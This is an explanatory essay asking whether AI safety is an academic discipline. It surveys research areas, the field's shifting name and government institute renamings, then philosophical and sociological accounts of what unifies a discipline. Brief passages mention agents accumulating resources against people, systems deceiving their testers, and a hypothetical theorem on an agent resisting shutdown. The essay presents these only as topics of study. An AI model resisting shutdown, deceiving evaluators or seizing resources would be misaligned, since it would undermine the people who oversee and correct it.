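# Whether AI safety is a discipline, and what its subject matter would be

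## AI safety research and the question of whether it is a discipline

AI safety is research on how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm, and the term also refers to the community of people who do it. They work in universities, AI companies, non-profit organisations and government institutes, and many first trained in another field, such as computer science, philosophy or engineering. They are united by wanting to prevent a danger, whereas an academic discipline is usually thought to be united by what it studies, as geology is by the Earth and linguistics by language. It is an open question whether a shared danger can also define a discipline, and whether it matters much if it can't.

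A discipline is a research community with its own journals, training, posts and standards of judgement. A field is any recognisable community of researchers working on related questions, with or without those institutions. The subject matter of a body of research is the things, facts or questions it investigates. Few people would deny that AI safety is a field. It is harder to say whether it is also a discipline, and whether a discipline must have its own subject matter.

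### What AI safety researchers do

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) divide AI safety research into theory, research on how current systems behave, and research on making those systems less harmful. Their definition is deliberately broad, because they think any research that aims to reduce harm from AI belongs. Some of the research they include would surprise people who call themselves AI safety researchers.

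Much of the theory is about agents, systems that can take long sequences of actions towards a goal without a person supervising each step. One well-known argument is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a capable agent would tend to gather them whatever its final goal, and this would eventually bring it into conflict with people. Theorists call this tendency instrumental convergence. They support the worry with small failures from reinforcement learning, the training method in which a system receives a numerical reward for doing well. In some cases, the programmers specify a reward that fails to capture what they wanted. In others, the system learns a goal that matches the intended one in its training environment but differs from it elsewhere.

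Robustness researchers study whether a model keeps working when its inputs change, especially when someone changes them on purpose. A careful study begins with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In red-teaming, testers act as malicious users. Evaluators measure what a model can do, including harmful things such as writing out a synthesis for a dangerous chemical.

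Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. Older work on explainable AI could show, for example, which part of a picture most affected a classifier's answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have a more ambitious goal. They trace the model's intermediate computations and try to give a causal account of how it gets from input to output. They do this partly because good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of safety if a system can deceive its testers.

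Oversight research studies how people can supervise a system that knows more than they do, a problem that grows as models improve. Developers already train language models on human ratings, which works because judging an answer is easier than writing one. It stops working once the rater can't tell a good answer from a bad one. In "debate", one proposed remedy, a model defends its answer against a second system, often a copy of itself, and a person picks the winner. Researchers can test such schemes by "sandwiching". They choose a task on which the model does better than the supervisor but worse than an expert, let the supervisor use the scheme, and have the expert mark the result. They hope that a scheme that passes this test will also work where no expert exists, but they can't check that case.

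AI safety research also includes governance, such as proposals to audit AI systems before and after release, or to require a licence to train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power.

AI safety research includes proofs, attacks on image classifiers, rating experiments and draft licensing rules, which have little method in common. Most of this work also fits clearly into another field, such as decision theory, machine learning, computer security or public policy.

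### A name that keeps moving

David Krueger's *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* (2026) is a participant's history of the field's name. Krueger was a founding research director at the UK's AI Safety Institute. He is not a neutral historian. In a fundraising appeal on the forum LessWrong, he describes his new organisation, which aims to end the race to build superintelligence.

According to Krueger, people worried about existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects) took up the phrase "AI safety" around 2015. He says they wanted legitimacy, though he offers only his own impression of their motive, and that the phrase helped because it also covered ordinary problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. His example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini credit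 with setting the field's early technical agenda. The paper describes "unintended and harmful behavior" arising from the poor design of real-world systems. That wording fits Krueger's account because it covers both a car crash and a rogue superintelligence.

Accounts of the early years of AI safety differ. In *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, the journalist Albergotti (2024) reported that for most of the previous decade a small group concerned with catastrophe had used the term colloquially. Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told him that the term had always been broad. She said that academic researchers and the trust and safety teams at technology companies did the founding work, and that the attempt to narrow the term was new.

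Both may be right about their own colleagues. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) traces separate origins for AI safety and for research on fairness in machine learning. AI safety formed around fears that AI systems would escape human control. Fairness research began among data-mining researchers who noticed bias in their systems, and it gained force from a ProPublica investigation of racial inequality in software for pretrial detention. By 2017 the fairness researchers had their own conference, while AI safety in 2021 still had only workshops at the big machine learning conferences. The two communities seldom met, so they could easily have used the same phrase to mean different things.

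The broad name no longer distinguished the people who had adopted it, so many moved to "alignment", which strictly means research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. Krueger noted in his 2021 doctoral thesis that "alignment" had become the more popular term for technical work on existential risk. As he recounts in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* (2026), many AI researchers had dismissed alignment as a problem that didn't exist until GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. GPT-3 would translate the name of a fruit if the user first typed a few examples of fruit names with their translations, but it did not follow instructions. Alignment techniques turned it into a product, and the word spread too, coming to mean roughly getting language models to do what people want.

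Krueger thinks the looser usage of "alignment" makes things look safer than they are. A developer who reports that a model is aligned may mean only that it seems so, and proving it is a separate problem that nobody has solved. Alignment also wouldn't be enough by itself, because a system could be aligned with a company that cares about profit and not about people. If that is right, alignment in the strict sense is only one part of what the safety community works on, so it can't define the whole.

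Other participants also complain that the terms keep shifting in meaning. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, prefers "alignment" to "safety" but expects to need another word soon. An essay of 31 March 2026, narrated by the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), separates "product alignment" from "superintelligence alignment" and warns that progress with products is making the community complacent. Krueger says people popularised the term "existential safety" to resist the dilution of "AI safety". He recalls that Yarin Gal, his fellow research director at the UK institute, accepted the label "AI safety researcher" but not the existential one. He adds that by 2026 "AI safety" was again shorthand for work on existential risk, though it still had wider uses. A researcher recently told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff,"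 and he thinks the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier.

The people in this dispute think the choice of label matters. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on extinction risk from AI, told Albergotti that preventing extinction and making bank loans fair are different problems and need different names. He also suspected bias researchers of widening the vocabulary to shut down work on extinction. One attendee at a White House advisory committee meeting feared that a term covering both bioweapons and content moderation would become a synonym for what conservatives call "woke AI". Krueger believes this happened and led to some rebranding as "AI security".

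### Governments drop the word

On 14 February 2025 the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), the new name reflected a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". But in the same announcement Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that security had been the focus from the start. Ten days later a ministerial statement, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces, still included risks coming "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The first kind is close to the old concern of existential risk researchers. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement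 on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) interprets the institute's partnership with a defence laboratory as a turn towards military and national security uses of AI.

The American change was more substantial. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Albergotti had described the original institute's mandate as ranging from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. Lutnick's statement, as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), limited the centre's evaluations to "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses the centre, described it as industry's main point of contact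 in government for testing. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece, took the new name as a sign that speed and competitiveness now came before long-term risk and public accountability.

By the autumn of 2026 the name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the new name on 12 October, when federal agencies were adjusting to an executive order that renamed AI "super intelligence". Dinner (2026) describes the change at NASA in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, still uses "AI safety" in its headline. It reports that the centre has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of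 its British counterpart's budget.

An institute's name is poor evidence of what its staff study, since "safety" had covered two rather different remits. If Nelson and Hogarth are right, the British institute's remit was always narrow and mostly just its name changed, whereas the American institute dropped part of its remit.

### Three questions that people run together

Someone who asks whether AI safety is a discipline may be asking whether a cohesive community of researchers exists, or what, if anything, unifies its work. They may also be asking whether that community should have the departments, degrees and journals of a discipline. Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others.

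Harding and Kirk-Giannini use "discipline" and "field" interchangeably for any recognisably cohesive community of researchers engaged in inquiry into a subject matter, and they think AI safety clearly qualifies. Their definition combines being a community with having a subject matter. But people can read each other's papers, share funders and attend the same workshops without all investigating the same thing, and the definition shouldn't rule out that possibility.

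Several things might unify the work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini weigh three conceptions of AI safety, based on harm of any kind, future catastrophes and the methods of safety engineering. Dean and colleagues suggest a shared taste in what makes a piece of work good. They describe AI safety researchers as admiring a system that can learn whatever humans might care about by observing human behaviour, while fairness researchers admire a precise computational version of a rule for distributing benefits. But their description of AI safety dates from 2021, and one of its four authors worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where that way of thinking was common. It has little to do with red-teaming a chatbot or drafting a licensing rule.

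Whether AI safety should become a discipline is a practical question, and the answers to the other two questions don't settle it. Someone could believe that preventing harm unifies the work and still want the researchers spread across existing departments, where statisticians and lawyers would check their work. It is also possible to see no unity in the work but want a discipline's institutions anyway, because the work needs competent referees.

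Whether AI safety is a discipline, and what its subject matter is, affects who should referee its papers. The editors of a specialist venue such as the Alignment Journal have to decide whose judgement to rely on. A decision theorist can check a proof about agents, but may have no view on whether its assumptions fit any system that engineers will build. As Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out, the boundaries of a discipline also affect what its members have to read, whom they work with and which lines of research they take seriously. These effects grow once journals, funding bodies and departments are organised around those boundaries.

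The boundaries of AI safety also affect who gets funding and who counts as an expert. In 2024, a researcher on racial bias could reasonably have seen the American institute as a place for her work, but she would not have expected the same of the British institute after February 2025. A legislature that wants to hear from "AI safety experts" will call people who study loss of control if it reads the phrase narrowly, and will add people who study surveillance or discrimination if it reads it broadly. Albergotti draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. He argues that no single body or profession has the capacity to handle every effect of AI, and asks his readers to imagine the American workplace safety agency also taking charge of discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions.

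### Six test projects

People can easily agree on a definition of AI safety in the abstract and still disagree about which cases it covers. The six projects here are invented, but each is of a familiar kind. They differ in method, in the size and timing of the harm, and in whether the researcher studies an AI system, people or mathematics. People have already argued over two of the topics, bias and self-driving cars. Ministers told the British institute not to work on bias, and Krueger uses the self-driving car as an example of how the term "AI safety" spread beyond its first users.

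- A theorem on shutdown. A philosopher writes down conditions on an agent's preferences, for instance that it can rank any two outcomes and that its rankings never go round in a circle. She then proves under which conditions such an agent has reason to resist when people try to switch it off. No actual AI system plays any part in the work.

- A study of a language model's internal features. Researchers record the activity inside a model while it processes text and look for patterns that go with a particular concept, such as a city or a false statement. They then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the model's output changes as they predicted.

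- An audit of a hiring model for racial bias. The auditors submit pairs of job applications that match except for signs of the applicant's race, and compare the scores. Employers already use the model, so any harm is happening now, to people looking for work.

- A robustness test of a self-driving car's vision. Engineers show the car's vision system road signs in fog, at odd angles and with stickers on them, and count the misreadings. A misreading could kill, though probably only a few people at a time.

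- A proposal to license large training runs. A lawyer drafts a rule under which no company may train a model above a set amount of computing power without a licence. Most of her effort goes into who would issue the licence, how inspectors would measure the computing power, and what would stop a company from moving abroad.

- A trial of whether chatbots help novices with laboratory biology. The experimenters assign people without laboratory training at random to work with a chatbot and the internet, or with the internet alone. Everyone attempts the same harmless procedures, which stand in for steps in making a dangerous pathogen, and the experimenters compare how many people in each group succeed.

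## What philosophers say makes a science one science

The six test projects share a purpose, since each could help someone prevent harm from an AI system, but they don't obviously study the same thing. Whether they could still belong to one science depends on what unifies a science, and philosophers disagree about that. Aristotle thought a science was unified by the single kind of thing it studies. In the 1970s, Dudley Shapere, Lindley Darden and Nancy Maull looked instead for a shared problem. Thomas Kuhn started from a community and the examples its members learn from, and Stephen Toulmin started from the ideals that scientists in a field pursue.

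Medicine is a good test case for all these accounts. It is old, and hardly anyone doubts that it is a discipline, but unlike other disciplines it is organised around a purpose rather than an object of study. Doctors study bones, bacteria, moods and hospital ventilation because all of them affect health. Oncology, the branch that deals with cancer, is narrower, but oncologists' work still ranges from sequencing genes to planning screening programmes.

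### One kind of thing

Aristotle's criterion comes from a strict view of scientific knowledge. In *Posterior Analytics*, he says that a person has scientific knowledge of a fact when she knows its cause and knows that the fact could not have been otherwise. She gets this knowledge by demonstration, a deduction whose premises are true and explain the conclusion. Proofs have to start somewhere, so the first premises need no proof. They must also be "appropriate" to what they prove, so a scientist can't take them from just anywhere.

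Later in the same work Aristotle gives the criterion: "A single science is one whose domain is a single genus". A genus here is a kind of thing, such as number. The science covers the basic members of the genus, the things composed of them, and their essential properties. Two sciences differ when their first premises have no common source and neither set derives from the other.

Arithmetic is about numbers and geometry is about magnitudes, such as lines, so for Aristotle nobody may prove a geometrical result by arithmetic unless the magnitudes are numbers. Judson (2019), in *Aristotle and Crossing the Boundaries between the Sciences*, calls this the no-crossing rule. He adds that a science's genus, the kind of thing it studies, must have some natural unity and cannot be an arbitrary collection. Two sciences can still study the same bodies in different ways. A mathematician and a physicist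 may both study the shape of the moon, but only the physicist treats it as the shape of a natural body.

Medicine fits this badly, as Aristotle knew. He remarks that the physician knows that circular wounds heal more slowly, and the geometer knows why. (Presumably wounds close from the edge, and a circle has the least edge for its area.) The explanation of a medical fact therefore comes from a science with a different genus. Judson thinks Aristotle meant this as a local exception, because most medical explanations have nothing to do with geometry. But according to Musametov, in *Attempts by Avicenna and Ibn al-Nafīs to Expand the Field*, the philosopher and physician Avicenna later used the passage to widen the range of proofs that could pass from one science to another.

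Judson's main claim is that Aristotle freely crossed the boundaries between sciences in his own research. Aristotle expected both the doctor and the natural scientist to state the causes of health and disease, up to a point. He let astronomers and natural scientists prove the same facts about the earth's shape and position in different ways. He needed metaphysics, astronomy and physics to work out how many immaterial substances there are. If Judson is right, the one-genus criterion describes at most a finished science laid out as a system of proofs, which no doctor has ever done for medicine.

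Aristotle gives a looser criterion in *Metaphysics*. People call a diet healthy because it preserves health, a drug because it produces it, a good complexion because it is a symptom of it, and a strong body because it is capable of it. These things don't belong to one genus, but one science deals with all of them because each has some relation to health. That science also covers disease, because the same science studies both of a pair of opposites.

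This is the closest Aristotle comes to saying that a purpose can unify a science. But he also holds that a science deals chiefly with what is primary, the thing on which the others depend and from which they get their names. A science of healthy things therefore needs an account of health. Medicine can hope to give one, because health is a state of living bodies that doctors can examine, so its purpose also gives it an object to study. It isn't clear whether every goal could play the same part. Aristotle mentions health only to illustrate his claim that there can be one science of being, and he doesn't address the question.

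### One problem

Aristotle's kinds exist whether or not anyone investigates them, but Shapere was more interested in how scientists come to treat some facts as belonging together. In *Discovery, Rationality, and Progress in Science*, an essay from the early 1970s, he observed that scientists at any given stage take a body of information, such as electricity, light or chemistry, as an object of investigation. He called such a body a domain, and in *Scientific Theories and Their Domains*, from the same period, he set four conditions for one. The items must be related, they must pose a problem as a group, the problem must be important, and science must be ready to deal with it. *Interfield Theories* (Darden and Maull, 1977) quotes one of his definitions, "related items about which there is a problem demanding a theory as an answer". Scientists who treat some facts as a domain therefore expect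 one answer to cover them, though they may be wrong.

Such a bet succeeded with electricity and magnetism. Rubbed amber and compass needles looked like separate subjects until 1820, when Hans Christian Ørsted found that an electric current deflects a compass needle. After that, physicists had good reason to treat the two subjects as one domain and look for a single theory of both, decades before James Clerk Maxwell supplied one.

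Linguistics is a harder case for Shapere. Mukherji argues in *Theories and shifting domains* (2017) that linguistic theory has changed so much that Panini, the ancient grammarian of Sanskrit, and Noam Chomsky hardly seem to be studying the same domain. He finds similar shifts within Chomsky's own school. Shapere could accept this, since he expected domains to change as scientists learned more. But if people still call the work linguistics after its domain changes, something other than the domain must make it the same science.

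Cancer research meets Shapere's conditions fairly well. A leukaemia and a lung tumour look like different diseases, but in both of them cells multiply without the usual restraints. Damage to the genes that control cell division seemed likely to explain both, so researchers had grounds to treat them together. Medicine as a whole doesn't meet the conditions, because making people well involves too many different problems. Nobody expects malaria, a broken leg and depression to have a shared explanation, and wanting to cure all three doesn't make one more likely. For Shapere, a problem can unify a science as a shared object of study can, provided that it is the sort of problem a theory could answer.

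Darden and Maull borrow Shapere's term "domain", but for them a domain is only one part of a field. They define a field as a set of ideas and techniques, deliberately leaving out institutions. A field has a central problem, a domain of facts related to that problem, techniques and methods, and explanatory goals that give researchers some expectation of what a solution will be like. It may also have concepts, laws and theories, though a field can exist for a time without any theory.

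Darden and Maull's clearest example is genetics. Its central problem was to explain patterns of inheritance, such as that of eye colour in fruit flies. Geneticists bred organisms, recorded the traits of the offspring, and mostly hoped to explain the results by material units, the genes. Gregor Mendel had already worked on the problem in this way with garden peas, but Darden and Maull say that he did not found a field. They date genetics to the years between 1900 and 1905, when Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns independently rediscovered Mendel's law and William Bateson promoted his experimental approach. In their view, a field begins when somebody sees a promising way to solve the problem and starts a line of research. By their definition, a geneticist used the techniques of genetics on its central problem, so someone who studied heredity by other means, or bred peas for food, was not a geneticist.

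A shared interest in a phenomenon is not enough to merge two fields. Geneticists and cytologists, who study cells under the microscope, were both interested in heredity, and by 1900 many cytologists thought that the hereditary material was in the chromosomes. But geneticists could not locate genes through breeding experiments, and cytologists could not see through a microscope how chromosomes produced particular traits. In 1903 and 1904, Walter Sutton and Theodor Boveri independently proposed that the genes were in or on the chromosomes. Because there are far fewer chromosomes than genes, they predicted that some genes would tend to pass to offspring together, and later findings confirmed this.

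Darden and Maull call this an interfield theory, one that explains how two fields are related. Genetics and cytology exchanged predictions, and some researchers used the techniques of both, but each field kept its own identity. Shapere would probably have said that the two domains had become one. Darden and Maull also consider whether the theory created a new field between the two, but reject that description as needlessly complicated. They would presumably be just as reluctant to declare a new field whenever researchers from several existing ones began to work together.

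Cytology is a harder case for Darden and Maull. Biologists solved its first central problem, finding the basic units of organisms, with the cell theory in the nineteenth century. Cytologists then turned to describing the different types of cells and the structures inside them. If a field's central problem alone defined it, cytology should then have become a new field. Darden and Maull treat it as the same field, which is reasonable, since the microscope and much of the knowledge carried over. But this means that something besides the central problem must help make it the same field.

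On Darden and Maull's account, medicine is too broad to be one field, because no single set of techniques fits the problem of keeping people well. Oncology fits better, because it has a central problem (how to prevent and treat cancer), a domain of facts about tumours and how long patients survive, and techniques such as biopsies, radiotherapy and drug trials. Counting it as a field still stretches their definition, since the central problems in their own examples are all problems of explaining or describing something. They allow that fields outside science might have some of the same elements, and a practical problem can certainly guide research. It's less clear that researchers can learn from a practical problem what kind of explanation to look for. A cell biologist who looks for a faulty gene in a tumour, for example, gets that idea from cell biology.

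### A community and its examples

Darden and Maull left the study of teachers, students and journals to sociologists, but Kuhn thought nobody could understand a science without them. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that scientists learn their trade from paradigms, by which he primarily meant particular achievements that later researchers take as models. A physics student learns what Newton's second law means by working through problems about pendulums and inclined planes, until she can see a new problem as a version of one she has solved. Kuhn called research modeled on such achievements normal science. He compared it to solving puzzles, because the researcher can assume there is a solution and knows roughly what it would look like.

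Readers complained that Kuhn used "paradigm" in too many senses, and in a 1969 postscript he separated two of them. He used "exemplars" for model solutions to scientific problems and "disciplinary matrix" for everything that the members of a scientific community share. The matrix includes the exemplars, equations such as Newton's second law, beliefs about what the world is made of, and values such as a preference for accurate predictions.

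Kuhn also says in the postscript that a paradigm governs, in the first instance, a group of practitioners rather than a subject matter. He admitted that this risks circularity, since the paradigm is defined as what the community shares and the community as the people who share the paradigm. His solution was that a historian can first identify the community by looking at who had similar training, reads the same literature and goes to the same meetings, and only then ask what these people have in common.

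Kuhn called the time before a science has a paradigm that its researchers generally accept its pre-paradigm period, a label that some writers also give to AI alignment. His examples include electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century, when almost every important experimenter had his own view of what electricity was. Each had to argue for his foundations from scratch, and since they didn't agree on what mattered, almost any observation could seem as relevant as any other. Then Benjamin Franklin produced a theory that could explain the Leyden jar, an early device for storing electric charge, and most researchers could stop arguing about foundations and work on details. In 1969 Kuhn conceded that the rival schools of such a period do have paradigms, but not the kind that makes normal puzzle-solving possible.

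Kuhn wrote that in most sciences, specialist journals, societies and a claim to a place in the curriculum tend to arrive with a group's first paradigm. He excluded medicine, technology and law because they exist mainly to meet an outside social need. A medical journal is therefore poor evidence of a medical paradigm, since doctors would want the journal anyway. He also thought that a pressing problem, such as finding a cure for cancer, may not be a puzzle at all, because it may have no solution.

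Even so, cancer specialists have found something like Kuhn's exemplars, which are model solutions that scientists extend to new cases. In the 1960s doctors began to cure some children of leukaemia by giving them several drugs in combination, and others soon adapted the method to Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system. But surgeons and radiotherapists learn from quite different cases, so Kuhn would probably have counted several communities within oncology. He didn't think a shared goal, such as curing cancer, was enough to make them one community.

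### Shared ideals

In *Human Understanding* (1972), Toulmin gave purposes a larger role than any of the others did. Darden and Maull report that when Darden asked him how disciplines differed from fields, he told her that a field is what a discipline is concerned with, and that "A discipline is an activity". In his account, the people engaged in a discipline share ideals, such as an ideal of what a complete explanation would be like, and their problems come from the gap between those ideals and what they can currently do.

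In what Toulmin calls a compact discipline, such as atomic physics, the members agree on specific, realistic ideals that everyone in the profession is expected to work towards. They have forums, such as journals and meetings, where they argue for new concepts or methods, and they judge those arguments by how far the change would bring them closer to their ideals. A diffuse discipline meets these conditions only loosely. In a would-be discipline, people hope to work this way but haven't yet agreed on the ideals, so they keep returning to arguments about fundamentals. Here Toulmin had in mind the behavioural sciences, including much of psychology and sociology. He thought a field could fall short because it had no agreed stock of problems, or because it lacked the professional organisation to work on them.

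The ideals don't have to be ideals of explanation. Toulmin discussed the law alongside the sciences, although judges aim to reach just decisions, not to explain anything. He later linked institutions to purposes more directly in a co-written textbook, quoted in *On Toulmin's Fields And Wittgenstein's Later Views On Logic* (2002), which attributes the differences between forums to the different needs of the enterprises they belong to. A courtroom and a physics conference have different rules because people go to them for different things.

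Medicine does well on this account, since doctors have a shared aim, professional duties that follow from it, and many places to argue about treatments. How compact it is depends on how definite the aim is. If oncologists agree that a treatment should help patients live longer, a trial can show which of two drugs is better. But some drugs shrink tumours without lengthening anyone's life, and others extend life by a few months but cause severe side effects. A trial alone can't settle whether such drugs are an improvement, because doctors and patients may disagree about what counts as one. Oncology therefore looks compact where survival is the agreed aim and more diffuse elsewhere.

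Toulmin's scheme is weakest on how broad a discipline is. Darden and Maull point out that he lists both physics and atomic physics as disciplines, and both biology and evolutionary biology, without saying how to tell a discipline from a part of one. He therefore can't say whether oncology is a discipline or a branch of one. Darden and Maull admit their own account has the same difficulty, and suspect that the right scale depends on the period and the historian's question.

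### What AI safety would need

Each account sets a different condition for counting AI safety as one science.

- By Aristotle's one-genus criterion, all the research would have to be about a single kind of thing, and its explanations would have to start from truths about that kind. If the kind is AI systems, someone has to explain how a licensing rule, or a theorem that mentions no actual system, is about them.

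- By his looser criterion, everything the researchers study would need some relation to one central thing, as drugs and diets have to health. The researchers would also need an account of that central thing. If it is safety, they have to be able to say what safety is, much as a doctor can say what it is for a body to be healthy.

- Shapere would ask for a group of facts that raise an important problem, with grounds for expecting one answer and some readiness to look for it. There would have to be reason to think, for instance, that a car misreading a road sign in fog and a hiring model giving lower scores to black applicants have related explanations.

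- For Darden and Maull, there would have to be a central problem, facts that bear on it, goals for explaining them, and techniques that yield information about the problem. A historian should be able to say roughly when researchers brought these together. It would also have to be wrong to describe AI safety as a set of links between machine learning, security, law and other fields that keep their own problems.

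- Kuhn would look for a community that a historian could pick out by its training and reading, and for model solutions that students learn and then extend to new cases. If AI safety resembles medicine in existing to meet an outside need, its journals and societies would not be good evidence that it has a paradigm.

- To be compact in Toulmin's sense, AI safety would need an ideal that its researchers agree on and could realistically pursue. It would have to be about as definite as longer survival is in a cancer trial, so that they could tell whether a new method was an improvement. They would also need forums in which they hold each other to it.

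## How new disciplines form and survive

Some sociologists define a discipline by its institutions, meaning the posts, departments, journals and societies through which researchers earn a living and judge each other's work. They think a scientific community is held together mostly by its training, reading and meetings, which Kuhn treated as only the historian's starting point. In their view, a shared subject may help, but researchers who have the institutions can manage without one. If they are right, AI safety could become a discipline even if nobody ever works out what a theorem on shutdown has in common with an audit of a hiring model.

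Disciplines in this sense are fairly recent. Menand (2010), in *The Marketplace of Ideas*, says they appeared with the modern research university, between 1870 and 1915. He sees them as an episode in the history of the division of labour, which suggests they could have turned out differently.

### Making a career of it

Ben-David and Collins (1966), in *Social factors in the origins of a new science*, studied the beginnings of psychology in Germany, France, Britain and the United States. They argued that a new science needs paid careers as well as good ideas to grow, because students won't take it up unless they expect to find posts.

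In 1879 Wilhelm Wundt, a physiologist who had become a philosopher, founded a laboratory at Leipzig, the first in psychology to stay in continuous operation. Ben-David and Collins call his change of profession "role hybridization", in which a person moves from one academic role to another and brings along the methods of the old one. Wundt could try to answer philosophers' questions about the mind with physiologists' instruments. According to *From Science to Therapy*, a history of applied psychology in Germany, the country's public universities had ten psychological institutes by the end of the century.

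By 1904 the United States had 49 psychological laboratories, 62 institutions offered at least three courses in psychology, and only three other sciences awarded more doctorates. By 1913 American psychologists were publishing more research than German ones. Sociology also grew faster in the United States than in France. Émile Durkheim introduced it in France at the end of the nineteenth century, but in 1930 the country still had only three chairs of sociology. The United States had about fifty full-time professors of sociology by 1910, and around 400 colleges taught it. France had Durkheim's ideas, so sociology's slower growth there probably had more to do with a shortage of university posts. These figures don't prove that, because a country with more colleges will have more professors of almost everything.

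Wundt's laboratory did not make experimental psychology an independent discipline in German universities. A psychologist with a chair in philosophy could run experiments, but philosophers had a say in who succeeded him. A few people can therefore have careers in a new science for decades even though its practitioners control no academic posts.

When psychology began, Wundt and his colleagues didn't set out to train practitioners, and Wundt warned against the "premature pursuit of practical applications". A field like AI safety starts with a practical aim, and people who want to prevent a danger usually can't put off applications for long.

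### Reputation and uncertainty

Counting posts doesn't show how the people who hold them work together. In *Changes in the social and intellectual organisation of the sciences* (1977), Whitley wanted sociologists to study which social arrangements suit which theoretical ideals, and what kinds of knowledge result. In a 1984 book, he described the sciences as organisations in which people work for reputation, and compared them on two variables.

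One variable is how much researchers depend on each other. Dependence is high when a researcher has to persuade her colleagues that her problem and approach are important, and when she has to build on their results and procedures for her work to count as a contribution. The other variable is how uncertain their tasks are. Uncertainty is high when researchers disagree about which problems matter, or when it isn't clear what a result means.

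A physicist who works at a particle collider depends heavily on others and faces little uncertainty about her task. She can't build a collider herself, so she has to convince a large group of colleagues that her measurement deserves time on it. She uses their software and their detector calibration, and they have agreed in advance how improbable a signal must be before they call it a discovery. Researchers in such a field have little freedom to choose eccentric problems, but they can tell fairly quickly whether somebody has solved a problem.

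A literary scholar writing about a novel is at the other extreme. She needs a library and some time. If one group of critics finds her approach uninteresting, she can publish in a journal run by another, and neither group has to use the other's conclusions. The two groups may not even agree on whether the novelist's intentions matter. Fields like hers tend to consist of loosely connected schools, and a school can last a long time without refuting its rivals.

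The two variables can also change separately. When a government puts all the money for a field into one programme, dependence rises because everyone has to satisfy the same committee, but uncertainty doesn't fall as a result. Researchers in a young field with one or two large funders may badly need each other's approval while disagreeing about what work deserves it.

Whitley's second variable, uncertainty, brings back some of what the philosophers wanted. Low uncertainty is close to Toulmin's agreed ideals, since researchers probably couldn't agree on their problems without some common understanding of what they are investigating. But Whitley doesn't assume that the intellectual and social sides match. The University of Copenhagen's *Social organization of knowledge* explains that he distinguished the intellectual organisation of the sciences, such as the periodic table, from their social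 organisation, such as the way a university divides its staff into departments.

### Departments that hire each other's graduates

In *Chaos of Disciplines* (2001), the sociologist Andrew Abbott explained why the division of universities into departments is so stable. *The Market Model and Growth and Decline of Academic Fields* (Brint et al., 2012) cites him for the point that disciplines organise both the national market for academic jobs and the subjects in which undergraduates take degrees.

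Most historians who stay in academia will need a job outside the department that trained them, so history departments rely on each other to hire their graduates and supply their new staff. A university has little reason to close its history department while others keep theirs, because it would have trouble attracting historians and its students would lose a degree that employers recognise. The undergraduate degree also gives the department a claim to posts when its research is out of fashion, because somebody has to teach the students.

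Abbott's account helps with linguistics, whose shifting domain was a problem for Shapere. Linguistics departments can keep hiring linguists while the theories change, and that may be enough to keep linguistics one discipline. The account is less helpful about how a discipline begins, because the first department in a new subject has no other departments to hire its graduates.

Critics describe the same mechanism less kindly. An article in Harvard Magazine argues that a discipline's most important product is "the production of the producers". Its members train their successors and decide who is qualified to judge their work, so outsiders can't easily compete. In 1969 the psychologist Donald Campbell complained of an "ethnocentrism of disciplines". *In Defense of Disciplines* (Jacobs, 2021) explains that Campbell worried that departments look inwards and give little or no attention to important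 topics that fall between them. Someone who works on such a topic may do good research and still find that no department considers her for a job. Abbott defended disciplines partly by arguing that knowledge about a particular problem is hard to apply to other problems.

### How a movement wins

Someone has to found a discipline's first departments. Mills, in *Difficult Folk?*, a political history of social anthropology, attributes that discipline to a few very ambitious people who depended on institutional patrons and were determined to defend their field. In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, Frickel and Gross (2005) define these movements as collective efforts to pursue a research programme against resistance from other scholars. They propose four conditions for success, based on a range of movements that included failures.

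A movement is more likely to arise when prominent scholars are unhappy with the main tendencies of the day. Discontent makes people ready to join, and prominent people risk less by expressing it. Newcomers can also bring discontent. In the 1960s, for example, women and African-American scholars who entered urban studies found that the accepted views didn't match their experience.

The movement then needs resources, such as research money, jobs, prestige and access to rare equipment or data. It also needs places where its members can spend time with potential recruits, like laboratories, conferences, retreats and graduate departments. A doctoral student who spends three years in a laboratory has many more chances to be won over than someone who reads one paper.

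Finally, members have to relate their ideas to the concerns of the people they want to recruit. Frickel and Gross connect this with intellectual identity. A biologist is more likely to join if she sees the new work as something a biologist like her ought to do. Frickel had already written a history of genetic toxicology, a field that scientists built around the danger of gene-damaging chemicals.

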